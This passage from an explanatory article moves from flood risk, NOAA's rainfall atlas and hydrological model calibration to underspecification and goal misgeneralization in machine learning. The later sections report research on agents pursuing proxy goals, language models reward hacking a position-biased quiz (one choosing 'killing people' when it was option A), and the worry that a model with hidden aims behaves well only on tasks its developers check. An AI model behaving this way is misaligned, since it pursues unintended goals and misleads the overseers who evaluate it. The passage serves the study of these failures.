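A design life level avoids this problem. It is the water level that a river has a chosen probability of exceeding at least once during a stated period, such as 10% between 2027 and 2076. If the annual chance of exceeding a given level stays constant, a 10% risk over 50 years requires an annual chance of about 0.21%, which corresponds to a 475-year flood. If the annual chance of exceeding any high level instead triples evenly over the 50 years, the engineer must choose a level with an annual chance of only about 0.1% at the start, which is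 roughly today's 950-year flood. Few records are long enough to estimate such a flood well, even without a trend.

Serinaldi and Kilsby urge engineers to understand what these return periods and risks mean before communicating them. A design life level is easier to explain to a town than a return period, because it gives the risk over a period people care about. But it is no more accurate than the annual probabilities used to calculate it.

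### What the US rainfall atlas does

Engineers who size storm drains and culverts often start from rainfall instead of river flow. In the United States, they rely on estimates from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Its current standard, Atlas 14, assumes stationarity and lists rainfall depths by location, storm duration and annual probability. NOAA is developing a replacement, Atlas 15, which will drop that assumption and for the first time account for future trends, up to 2100.

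Atlas 15 will have two volumes. Volume 1 will give estimates for the present that account for changes in past observations. This resembles the frozen trend, since it updates the estimate to the present without projecting further change. For the projections in Volume 2, NOAA will refine the coarse output of climate models to a local scale, calculate the relative change in heavy rainfall, and adjust the Volume 1 estimates by that percentage. If Volume 1 gave 8 inches for some storm and the models implied a 10% increase, Volume 2 would give 8.8 inches.

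Volume 2 does not extrapolate the trend in the rainfall record, so the poor results of extrapolation in the test by Luke and colleagues don't count directly against it. Its accuracy depends on the climate models and on Volume 1, where errors can come from simple mistakes in the data. While updating part of Atlas 14, NOAA's staff found that someone had archived 11.10 inches of rain at Murfreesboro, North Carolina, during Hurricane Floyd in 1999 as 1.10 inches. NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) explains that losing one of the highest values in a record can significantly change the estimates. Such a mistake early in a record could also make later storms look like the start of a trend.

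NOAA can reduce such sampling errors by pooling data from several nearby stations to estimate the rarest storms at each one. Pooling does not require a longer record, which is a considerable advantage if old years may no longer be representative.

Projections for Florida give some idea of the uncertainty. The US Geological Survey's *Development of Projected Depth-Duration-Frequency Curves for Precipitation in Florida* (2026) uses six sets of localised climate projections to calculate change factors, which engineers would multiply by Atlas 14's rainfall depths. For 2050–89, the median factors range from 1.01 to 1.63, depending on the dataset, region, storm length and return period. When all six datasets are pooled, the range narrows to 1.04–1.23, so much of the spread seems to come from the choice of dataset.

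The datasets mostly agree that design rainfall will increase, as the factors are generally above 1 and tend to be larger for rarer storms. But depending on which dataset an engineer used, they might add almost nothing to a storm drain's design rainfall or increase it by more than half. The choice of dataset also matters more than the choice of period. For 2020–59, the pooled factors already range from 1.04 to 1.18. Nobody can yet check the later projections against observations, so the comparison measures how much the projections disagree, not their predictive skill.

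NOAA plans to organise Volume 2 by global warming level. In a questionnaire, it asks public reviewers which levels they would use, from 1.5°C to 5°C. Organising it this way lets NOAA estimate how warming affects heavy rainfall without predicting how much warming there will be. Engineers still have to judge that themselves when they choose which level to design for.

Culverts and drainage systems may have to last 50 years or more, but Jeremy Porter of the nonprofit First Street Foundation expected even the present-day estimates in Volume 1 to be out of date "very quickly", according to the Daily Herald's *NOAA was developing tool to help communities prepare for extreme rainfall* (2025). Relying on present-day estimates works only if someone keeps updating them, and Congress funded Atlas 15 with one-time money.

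Projections may not always make construction more expensive. In the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Good news for engineers* (2025), the geologist Dan Walker notes that in some places a careful analysis might find little expected change, or change in the opposite direction. Engineers there might be overdesigning. This is a reason to prefer local estimates, where they are reliable, to a uniform national safety margin.

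Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review of Volume 2 in spring 2025, and in July the Daily Herald reported that the department had suspended the work indefinitely, although the research was almost complete. The news came soon after flash floods in Texas had killed at least 130 people. ASCE says that the pause began on July 10 and that work resumed barely a week later, but *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*, from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, says that the administration paused contracts for about a month. NOAA then received permission to continue both volumes through fiscal year 2026, according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News. That fiscal year ended on September 30, 2026.

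The schedule has slipped since then. In February 2026, NOAA had finished its preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states and expected to release them by the end of March. By May, it had pushed that target back to September. NOAA must then hold a 60-day public review and address the comments, so even on the May schedule it could hardly publish final estimates much before the end of 2026. Until the final estimates are published, Atlas 14 remains the national standard. Its estimates for some states, including Illinois, date from 2004.

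## Why can a model match its record and still fail in a new climate?

Hydrologists use a rainfall-runoff model to turn a rainfall projection such as NOAA's into a projection of river flow. The model calculates flow from the weather over the river's catchment (the land that drains into it). It can reproduce decades of measured flow and still be badly wrong about the effects of drier or warmer weather, even though being able to test such weather makes it seem safer than extending a trend in flood peaks. One reason is that the model may contain errors that cancel out in the old climate but not in the new one.

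### Errors that cancel out

Most rainfall-runoff models track water through several stores. Rain fills a store that represents the soil, evaporation empties it, and the surplus drains to the river through other stores that delay it. The model's parameters include how much water the soil can hold and how quickly each store drains. Hydrologists can't measure most of these for a whole catchment, so they calibrate the model by running it on past weather with many parameter values and keeping the values that bring the simulated flow closest to the measured flow.

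A common measure of closeness is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the measured flows and their average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than always predicting the average flow scores 0.

A simple, made-up model shows how a good score can mislead. Suppose it calculates a year's runoff, in millimetres of water spread over the catchment, as

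runoff = c × G − E

Here G is the rain collected by a gauge, c corrects for the rain the gauge misses, and E is the year's evaporation. Suppose the gauge catches 80% of the rain, so the correct value of c is 1.25, and the true evaporation is 600 mm. The gauge collects 800 mm in an average year. Three sets of parameters then fit that year perfectly.

| Correction c | Evaporation E | Runoff when the gauge collects 800 mm | Runoff when it collects 560 mm |
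|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (true) | 600 mm (true) | 400 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.00 | 400 mm | 400 mm | 160 mm |
| 1.50 | 800 mm | 400 mm | 40 mm |

The second set leaves out 200 mm of rain and 200 mm of evaporation, so its two errors cancel. They nearly cancel in other ordinary years too. If the gauge's yearly total stayed between 760 and 840 mm throughout the record, neither wrong set would ever differ from the true one by more than 10 mm, which errors in measuring rain and flow could easily hide. But if the climate dries and the gauge collects 30% less, a reservoir manager relying on the second set would expect 60% more water than arrives. (Evaporation would also fall somewhat in a real drought. The example holds it fixed to keep the arithmetic simple.)

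In 2006 the hydrologist James Kirchner distinguished between getting the right answers and getting them for the right reasons. All three sets give the right answers for the old climate, but only the first does so for the right reasons, and no one can tell from the record which set that is.

### Equifinality

Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, argues that this is common in hydrology. Equifinality means that many different models or parameter sets represent a system acceptably, given the available data, and are hard to reject. The term has long been used in the study of landforms, where quite different processes may produce similar hills or valleys. When hydrologists run a reasonably complex model with thousands of parameter sets, they commonly find good fits scattered widely, not only around the best one. The best one may also change if they calibrate on different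 data.

Part of the cause is that hydrologists add processes to their models to make them more realistic. Each process adds parameters, often without new measurements to determine their values. Beven thinks even a mathematically perfect model would have this problem, because the rainfall measurements fed into it and the flow measurements used to check it both contain errors.

Hydrologists disagree about what to do. One group, at the University of Arizona, has preferred to look for better ways to find the optimal parameters. Beven and Binley instead developed GLUE (Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation), which keeps the acceptable parameter sets and uses the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. In the example above, it would give a range of 40 to 160 mm for the drier climate, which is wide but includes the true value. Critics object that the modeller decides subjectively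 what counts as a good fit, so the results are not true probabilities. Beven replies that the usual statistical methods assume the model's structure is correct and treat its faults as measurement errors.

Both sides have a point, but a planner sizing a reservoir seems better off with a rough range than with a precise estimate from one arbitrary set. The range can still be too narrow, because it covers only the models that somebody tried. If all of them omit the same process, they may agree and all be wrong.

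### Testing a model on a different climate

In an ordinary split-sample test, like the one Luke and colleagues ran on flood records, the two halves of the record may have had much the same climate. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed making the test as hard as the model's intended task. The scheme has four levels of test: on a different period, a neighbouring catchment, a period with a contrasting climate, or a neighbouring catchment and a contrasting climate together. The third level is the differential split-sample test. To check whether a model will work in a drier climate, for example, a hydrologist calibrates it on wet years and tests it on dry ones.

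In the made-up catchment, a single dry decade would expose the two wrong parameter sets. Klemeš still thought such tests had rather modest power, and he regarded passing them as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate. A record contains only contrasts that have already happened, and future changes may well be larger.

Southeast Australia is a good place for the test because its rainfall varies so much. Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, used 216 catchments there, most with records from 1974 to 2006. They calibrated three models, with four, six and seven parameters, on every possible ten-year window and tested each calibration on every window that did not overlap with it. Most catchments provided 156 such tests. For each test, they compared the model's error with the error it would have had if calibrated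 on the test window itself.

Using a model outside its calibration period raised the error by 18–20% even when average rainfall was similar. When the calibration decade was 15% wetter than the test decade, the error rose by about 30% for two of the models and 40% for the third. It rose less when the models moved from a dry decade to a wetter one. The models overestimated runoff when calibrated in a wetter decade and underestimated it when calibrated in a drier one. When rainfall differed by 10–20% and potential evaporation by 1–2%, estimates of average runoff were typically wrong by about 20%.

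Errors of this size are unsurprising in a dry region. On average, only 15% of the rain in these catchments became runoff. If the other 85% evaporates, a model that overestimates evaporation by 5% will underestimate runoff by about 28%. Coron and colleagues did find the largest errors in catchments where relatively little rain reached the river.

The averages hide large differences between rivers. On the Rose River, the model simulated similar flows whether the researchers had calibrated it on wet or dry decades. On Pranjip Creek, where the climate had varied similarly, the simulated flows differed widely, and ranking them by size gave almost the same order as ranking the calibration decades by wetness. Coron and colleagues found no link between the size of the problem and the characteristics of the catchments. Engineers therefore have to test a model on their own river, since its success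 on another is little reassurance.

Model complexity does not explain the results either, since the six-parameter model had the largest bias and the seven-parameter model the smallest. Differences in temperature had little effect on overall error, but this is weak evidence about how the models would perform under global warming, because runoff in these catchments depends mainly on rainfall and temperatures differed far less between the decades than they may between now and the end of this century.

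Some models have passed the differential split-sample test. Andréassian (2009) tested the four-parameter model on 600 French catchments. Its median efficiency was 0.80 in the ordinary split-sample test and 0.79 in the differential one, but 0.55 when it simulated a catchment it was not calibrated on. However, Coron and colleagues, who included Andréassian, later avoided comparing Nash–Sutcliffe scores between contrasting periods. The score divides a model's error by the variability of the flow, so it can change just because that variability changes. The French result may also reflect milder contrasts in climate.

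### Why a model failed in Austria

Merz and colleagues (2011) calibrated HBV, a widely used type of model, on 273 Austrian catchments. When they ran it with parameters from 1976–1981 and weather from 2001–2006, it overestimated median flows by 15% and high flows by 35%. Rainfall and temperature had both risen between the two periods. The model turned the extra rain into extra flow, but the rivers' annual flow had stayed about the same.

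Equifinality could explain this, because five years of data might not be enough to determine the parameters. Blöschl and Parajka, in *Why does a conceptual hydrological model fail to correctly predict discharge changes*, tested that explanation and several others on 156 Austrian catchments. Over 35 years, annual runoff in their baseline simulation rose 95 mm more than measured runoff did. They then changed one thing at a time to see how much each change reduced this gap.

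| Change | Part of the 95 mm gap explained |
|---|---|
| Correcting for the changing number of rain gauges | 39 mm |
| Using satellite data on vegetation to calculate evaporation | 36 mm |
| Calibrating on 25 years instead of 5 | 5 mm or less |
| Adding snow cover data to the calibration | 5 mm or less |

So a longer record barely helped. If the first two effects simply add up, they account for about four-fifths of the gap.

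Those two causes have different implications for the future. The number of rain gauges had varied, which distorted the apparent change in rainfall. Blöschl and Parajka point out that this data error should not affect a simulation driven by climate projections, once hydrologists have calibrated the model with corrected data. The failed test therefore exaggerated how badly the model would do in future. The other cause was a fault in the model itself. As the vegetation changed, plants returned more water to the air, which the baseline model could not represent. No choice of parameters would properly make up for this missing process, and the process is likely to matter in many other regions as they warm.

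Uncertainty from equifinality is only part of the problem. A model can fail a contrasting test because the record did not determine its parameters, because it lacks a process that became important, or because the measurements themselves changed. Hydrologists need to know which cause is responsible before they can fix it. Adding a different kind of measurement helped in Austria, where twenty more years of the same kind had done little.

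### Neural networks that predict rivers

A neural network can learn to predict a river's flow from data, without a hydrologist specifying how water moves. Researchers often use an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes daily weather in sequence and keeps a memory of earlier days. The memory helps because snow and wet soil release water long after it falls. LSTMs trained on many catchments have predicted streamflow considerably more accurately than models based on physical processes. But a standard LSTM is not constrained to conserve water, and accurate predictions for past weather do not show that it has learned to.

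Yokoo, Ishida and colleagues (2021), in *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships*, trained an LSTM to predict flow from precipitation and temperature in a snowy catchment, and it fitted the measured flow well. When they gave it inputs with no precipitation, it still predicted low flow in winter and high flow in the snowmelt season. It had apparently learned to associate warm spring weather with high flow, whether or not there was snow to melt.

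A warming climate could expose the same flaw. In 2022 two hydrologists at Cornell University trained an LSTM and three process models on daily flows from 15 catchments in California. They then kept the historical precipitation but raised the temperature in the input data. More water should evaporate in warmer weather, so a smaller share of the precipitation should reach the river, except where glaciers are melting. All three process models predicted this. The LSTM correctly predicted that runoff would shift from summer towards winter, but in some catchments it also predicted that a larger share of the precipitation would reach the river.

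The hydrologists tried two ways of adding physics to the LSTM. Training it to predict streamflow along with the process models' evaporation and soil moisture did not correct the error. Adding a process model's evaporation as an input made its projections more realistic with only one of the three process models. They had more success with an LSTM trained on over 500 catchments across the United States. A network trained on both hot and cool places can plausibly use data from the hot ones to predict how a cool one will respond to warming. Swiss results were consistent with this. An LSTM did worse in wet or dry regimes that were missing from its training data, but matched simple process models after training on a broader range of climates.

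Broad training data did not solve the problem, though. In later work, the Cornell hydrologists Wi and Steinschneider found that the national LSTM predicted unrealistically large water losses of 25% under warming. An LSTM for the Great Lakes region had the same fault. The Californian network had erred in the opposite direction, so engineers cannot correct all such projections in the same way. Wi and Steinschneider concluded that a network's design and inputs may need to take physical considerations into account.

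The benchmark *HydroTuring* (2026) tests hydrologic models on artificial weather for which physics limits the plausible answers. One of its case studies is an LSTM built for flood forecasting. Under a constant 2.5 mm of rain a day, the model's runoff settled at a steady 0.63 mm, as it should have. The model also kept runoff within the limits set by precipitation and produced more runoff in a wetter catchment. But it failed every test with weather outside its training range. When 120 mm of rain was added, for instance, its runoff at one point was 0.18 mm a day lower than without the added rain.

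The LSTM's response to warming had the right sign, but in three out of five runs it was weaker than the benchmark's minimum. It became stronger when the testers also updated the fixed numbers that describe each catchment's climate. So the network had learned part of the effect of climate from those numbers rather than from the daily weather. Someone who warmed the weather without updating the numbers would underestimate the change in flow.

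*HydroTuring* also suggests why conserving water is not enough. A model can keep runoff below precipitation and still be wrong about how much water evaporates. Other evidence for physical constraints is also mixed. LSTMs trained on hundreds of catchments have predicted extreme floods better than process models, even when researchers withheld the largest floods from training. A version built to conserve water did slightly worse than the standard LSTM. But Behfar, Booij and Nourani found that two conventional rainfall-runoff models outperformed an older type of AI model and a deep learning model in the differential split-sample test. Combining the conventional models with the older AI model improved performance.

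These results need not conflict, because a larger flood in a familiar climate is a different test from a familiar storm in a warmer one. Tests on past floods can also be checked against measurements, but nobody has measured these rivers in a much warmer climate, so the researchers had to judge the networks in the warming experiments against physical reasoning and other models. Those comparisons are good evidence against a network that gets the direction of change wrong, but weaker evidence when the dispute is over the size of a loss, since process models can also mispredict evaporation, as one did in Austria.

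### Underspecification in machine learning

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related problem in machine learning. Underspecification means that the data do not determine which of several equally good solutions a system learns. These solutions may do equally well on new data from the training distribution but behave differently after a distribution shift. Developers who test only on data like the training data cannot tell them apart, just as a hydrologist could not tell the three parameter sets apart in ordinary years.

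Equifinality and underspecification are similar enough that some of the same remedies apply to both. Developers can remove the ambiguity with data from a contrasting situation, if they can find or create one. They can also train several systems and see where their predictions differ, much as GLUE does with parameter sets, although systems that agree may share a mistake.

The correction c in the made-up model refers to something real, so a hydrologist could measure it by installing a better gauge beside the old one. This remedy is harder to apply to a neural network, which may have millions of parameters that generally have no such meaning individually. A developer usually has to study the behaviour of the whole network, as *HydroTuring* does with its artificial storms.

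An AI agent's training may also leave its goal ambiguous, as it did in CoinRun. Rainfall-runoff models offer no example of this, because they don't pursue goals. When one predicts too much water in a drought, that is a capability failure, because the model has become worse at its only task. The CoinRun agent kept its skill, so a test that measured only skill would have found nothing wrong.

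## How does a trained system come to pursue the wrong goal in new conditions?

A system can come to pursue the wrong goal because training rewards behaviour, and several goals may produce the rewarded behaviour. In CoinRun, training could have favoured the intended goal only if it had included situations that distinguished that goal from the others, such as a level with the coin in the middle, and it included none.

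### Why correct feedback can leave the goal open

Shah and colleagues give an example that needs no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for a customer, Alice, from her past choices. It looks for weights on price, number of stops and flying at night that fit those choices, then uses them to score the available flights and books the one with the highest score. Alice dislikes all three, and her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. But the weights 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who likes expensive night flights, fit her past choices equally well. The new choice in the table is made up.

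| Choice | Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the wrong weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | Price 7, non-stop, night | **−10** | **9** |
| | Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| | Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Past | Price 8, non-stop, night | **−11** | **10** |
| | Price 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| | Price 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |
| New | Price 4, non-stop, day | **−4** | 4 |
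| | Price 8, non-stop, night | −11 | **10** |

Each past choice included only one non-stop flight, so a strong dislike of stops was enough to explain what Alice chose. More choices like these would not correct the assistant, but one choice between two non-stop flights might.

The weights the assistant learns depend partly on chance and partly on its inductive biases, the tendency of a model and its training method to find some solutions more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn a proxy goal when the proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal, for example because it involves simpler features or because the system achieves it more often and so gets more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who care more about food and love than about maximising their number of descendants.

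They also name two preconditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it may memorise sequences of actions and fail in new conditions. There must also be a proxy goal for the agent to learn. Both preconditions are easy to meet in realistic tasks, so they don't help much to predict when the problem will occur.

Goal misgeneralization differs from specification gaming, in which the reward is flawed and the system earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. A system with a misgeneralized goal scores badly in new conditions even by its training reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen at once, and it can be hard to tell which has happened. For example, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest it had learned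 to be informative from harmless questions and did the same with harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such advice in training.

### Coins, mazes and keys

Langosco and colleagues provided the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They trained the CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels. When they placed the coin at random in 2% of those levels, the agent became much better at going to the coin in new levels, and more randomisation helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can fail when situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one are present but rare, but in CoinRun a small share of them made a large difference.

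Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. When they made the coin invisible to the original agent, its score barely changed, so it had probably been hitting coins by accident. Langosco's agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that ignored it would have, which suggests that it also had a weak tendency to seek the coin.

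The problem was harder to fix in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. Unless the region was quite large, these agents still relied on the corner, even though it no longer reliably led them to the cheese. So developers can't assume that a little variety in training will always fix the problem.

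In another maze, the researchers trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

The proxy can be an imperfect match for the intended goal. In the game Keys and Chests, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test the ratio was reversed, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys displayed in a corner of the screen.

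The CoinRun agent had also learned two different proxies, one in its actor, which chooses actions, and one in its critic, which estimates how much reward will follow and so guides the actor's training. The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. Because the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the actor had learned to move right, correcting the critic alone might not have corrected the agent's behaviour.

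### When an agent changes its own environment

In these experiments, researchers changed the conditions. An agent can also change them itself by becoming more skilful. Shah and colleagues put an agent on a 10-by-10 grid with ten trees and gave it one point for each tree it chopped. New trees grew at random, more often when more trees were standing. With n trees left, and n below ten, the chance of a new tree at each step was

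max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

The chance of regrowth is about 29% with nine trees, 17% with three, 9% with one and one in a million with none. An agent could therefore cut the forest down to its last few trees and still see fairly steady regrowth, but chopping the last tree would end its supply for a very long time. The best policy is to chop sustainably, leaving trees alone when they are scarce.

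The agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase and no way to reset the forest. The researchers ran 256 copies of the grid at once. At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so most grids had ten trees. As it learned to chop, its reward rose. At this stage, learning to chop faster served both the goal "chop as fast as possible" and the goal "chop sustainably", because the agent still chopped too slowly to deplete the forest.

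The agent then became good enough at chopping trees to destroy the forest. The researchers measured its affinity for trees on a scale where 0 means chopping no more than a random agent would and 1 means chopping as greedily as possible. Around its first peak in reward, its affinity was still clearly positive when only one to three trees were left. It cleared most of the grids completely, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time.

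Eventually the agent learned to leave the last three trees alone, and the forest began to recover. By the end, it had almost no affinity for trees when there were six or fewer and a strong affinity when there were seven or more. The grids usually held six to nine trees. When the researchers set the chance of regrowth on bare ground to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could never recover.

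Shah and colleagues count slower chopping among the agent's abilities, since it could already chop at different speeds. That is a reason not to call the collapse a capability failure, even though the agent had not yet learned about sustainability. The long delay before it changed doesn't show that it lacked the ability either, because an agent on a bare grid gets almost no experience to learn from. Whichever kind of failure it was, someone monitoring only the agent's reward would have seen its best results so far just before the collapse.

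### Predicting which goal a system will learn

Most of these examples are weak evidence of how common the failure is, because researchers designed them to produce it. The agent that followed a misleading partner to the wrong spheres is an exception, as that example involved "no coaxing at all", according to the online discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*. Shah and colleagues called for a systematic study of how often features that stay fixed in training cause trouble when they change.

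One conjecture is that systems tend to learn the simplest goal that works in training. The blog post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* argues that a simple goal constrains fewer of a network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce it and training is more likely to reach one of them. This fits the tree-chopping agent, which chopped indiscriminately before it learned a more complicated rule. The post does not test this idea, and the idea does not clearly predict which goal a system will learn when the choice is between a colour and a shape.

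Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes, some with one object and others with two in succession. They then had each agent choose between two objects, testing each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects 100 times.

The agents might have behaved erratically, since their training had never involved such choices. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

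1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For about 90% of the remaining pairs, scores fitted to three-quarters of the data correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Preferences this consistent are good evidence that the agents had something like goals, even where training had not specified them.

In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. This is not a general rule, because Langosco's agent followed colour when it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The particular shape or colour may matter more, as crosses had the strongest influence in the mazes and black had the weakest.

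The order of training also mattered, and reversing it could significantly change an agent's final preferences. Agents trained on a second object still valued features of the first, even if those features no longer earned any reward. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features. Developers train large language models in several stages too, so a correct reward in the last stage may not erase a proxy learned in an earlier one, although agents in mazes are very different from language models. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicted an agent's preferences well from its sequence of training tasks, even for types of training it hadn't been fitted to.

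### Wrong goals in language models

A language model can misgeneralize from a few examples in its prompt, without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the model was supposed to ask for their values before answering. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was, as if its goal were to ask at least one question before answering.

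Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close equivalent of CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on multiple-choice maths problems where the correct answer was always option A, so the models could earn the full reward by solving the problems or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the problems right, compared with 82% without the biased training.

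Some of the models could still do arithmetic, so this was not simply a capability failure. In one problem, a biased model worked out that one juice box cost 2 dollars more than another, but it chose option A when 2 was option D. An AI judge found that Qwen2.5 3B had reasoned correctly but chosen the wrong option in 66% of cases, compared with 6% after training with shuffled answers. A stricter check, which looked only for the right number in the reasoning, gave 19% and 0%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the model had kept some skill that it wasn't using to choose its answer.

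The habit also spread beyond maths. Mishra and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. After the biased training, it chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A, but never when it was option B. It had learned to choose A regardless of content. This result comes from a single question put to the most susceptible model. Most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option.

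Further training with shuffled answers helped some models more than others. When killing was option A, Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose it 70% of the time, and some models kept favouring A on general-knowledge questions. A developer who checked only the maths scores could wrongly conclude that the training had fixed a model. Larger Qwen models avoided the shortcut from the start, but size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B learned the shortcut despite being larger than several models that did better.

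### Models built to fail outside their training tasks

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models that get worse at some tasks when trained on others. They began with two policies, or rules of behaviour, named Alice and Bob. Both are given the same science questions, each labelled A or B. Alice answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, while Bob does the opposite. The researchers trained a small language model to imitate a mixture of the two, so that it introduced itself as Alice or Bob about half the time each.

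They then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model learned to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. It hadn't lost any knowledge, because the same questions appeared under both labels. Training on B questions had the reverse effect.

Barzdukas and colleagues explain this with a simple model of training. Suppose the system follows policy i with probability w_i, that this policy earns an average reward r_i in training, and that the average over all policies is R. Reinforcement learning adjusts a number for each policy, and a higher number gives the policy a higher probability. Following the gradient changes that number at the rate

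w_i × (r_i − R)

In this idealised model, training never improves any policy and only changes how often the system follows each one. Policies that earn less than the best eventually die out. If two policies tie for the best reward in training, the probability of the one that started out more likely grows faster, so its lead increases.

The researchers used the same method to imitate a shift in task coverage, where users bring kinds of tasks that were missing from training. They used six labels and twenty policies, one for each possible set of three labels to answer. After training on labels A, D and F, the model answered about 60% of those questions correctly and none of the others. The worry is that a model with hidden aims might use training to learn which tasks its developers check, and behave well only on those.

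Another version used questions marked with years from 2024 to 2027. One policy was to answer questions up to 2024 and refuse later ones, and two others had cutoffs of 2025 and 2026. The initial model followed the 2024 policy 78% of the time. After training on 2025 questions, it followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and after training on 2026 questions, it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Each update fixed the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Developers who regularly retrain a model on recent tasks could likewise keep fixing the previous year's failures while the model still fails on new tasks.

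The formula helps explain the middle step. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answer 2025 questions, so they earned the same reward in that round of training. But the researchers had put three times as many examples of the 2025 policy into the initial mixture, and the model ended up following that policy.

The zeros were inevitable, because none of the policies answered questions in 2027 or answered all six labels. The experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how likely they are. A more natural model would presumably also contain a policy of answering in every year. That policy would score the same as the others in training and might win if it started out common enough.

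The labels are also artificial, but the effect did not depend on them. When the researchers replaced them with two real kinds of question, reading comprehension and science, training on either kind still reduced accuracy on the other to zero. Less obvious cues may also work. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that learned to behave safely or unsafely depending on a prompt's writing style, in training that deliberately contained loopholes.

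### When behaviour justifies ascribing a goal

Shah and colleagues define goals using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which explains a system's behaviour by treating the system as if it had beliefs and desires. By this definition, a system can have many goals at once. In training, the CoinRun agent had the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. Its behaviour in the test ruled out the first goal.

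The definition can be applied without looking inside the system, but it may be too broad. Under it, Shah and colleagues include image classifiers, such as one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. They suggest its goal was to detect rulers. Langosco and colleagues think capabilities and goals are hard to separate in such systems. In reinforcement learning, capabilities correspond roughly to information about how the environment works, and goals to information about what earns a reward, but a classifier has no such division. If every misleading correlation counts as a goal, the term "goal misgeneralization" adds little to "underspecification".

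Langosco and colleagues developed a test to estimate whether a system is pursuing a goal or following a fixed routine, and tried it on artificial paths across a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led straight to the goal's old location, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a goal-seeking agent had produced them. For paths that mostly wandered at random, it gave about 7%. The test therefore separated goal misgeneralization from capability failure, but it requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

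What a language model says it wants can be a poor guide to its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that models choose consistently between pairs of outcomes. They then offered models the preferred outcomes as incentives for good essays, translations and other writing, and concluded that consistent choices are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model in other settings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that preferences also change substantially with the task, such as writing a news article or a video script.

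A model's apparent beliefs can also mislead. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) as acceptable. They hoped this would keep models that later learned to reward hack from becoming broadly misaligned. The models described reward hacking favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. It therefore seems safer to ascribe a goal to a language model only in contexts where someone has tested its behaviour.

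### Whether "misgeneralization" is the right word

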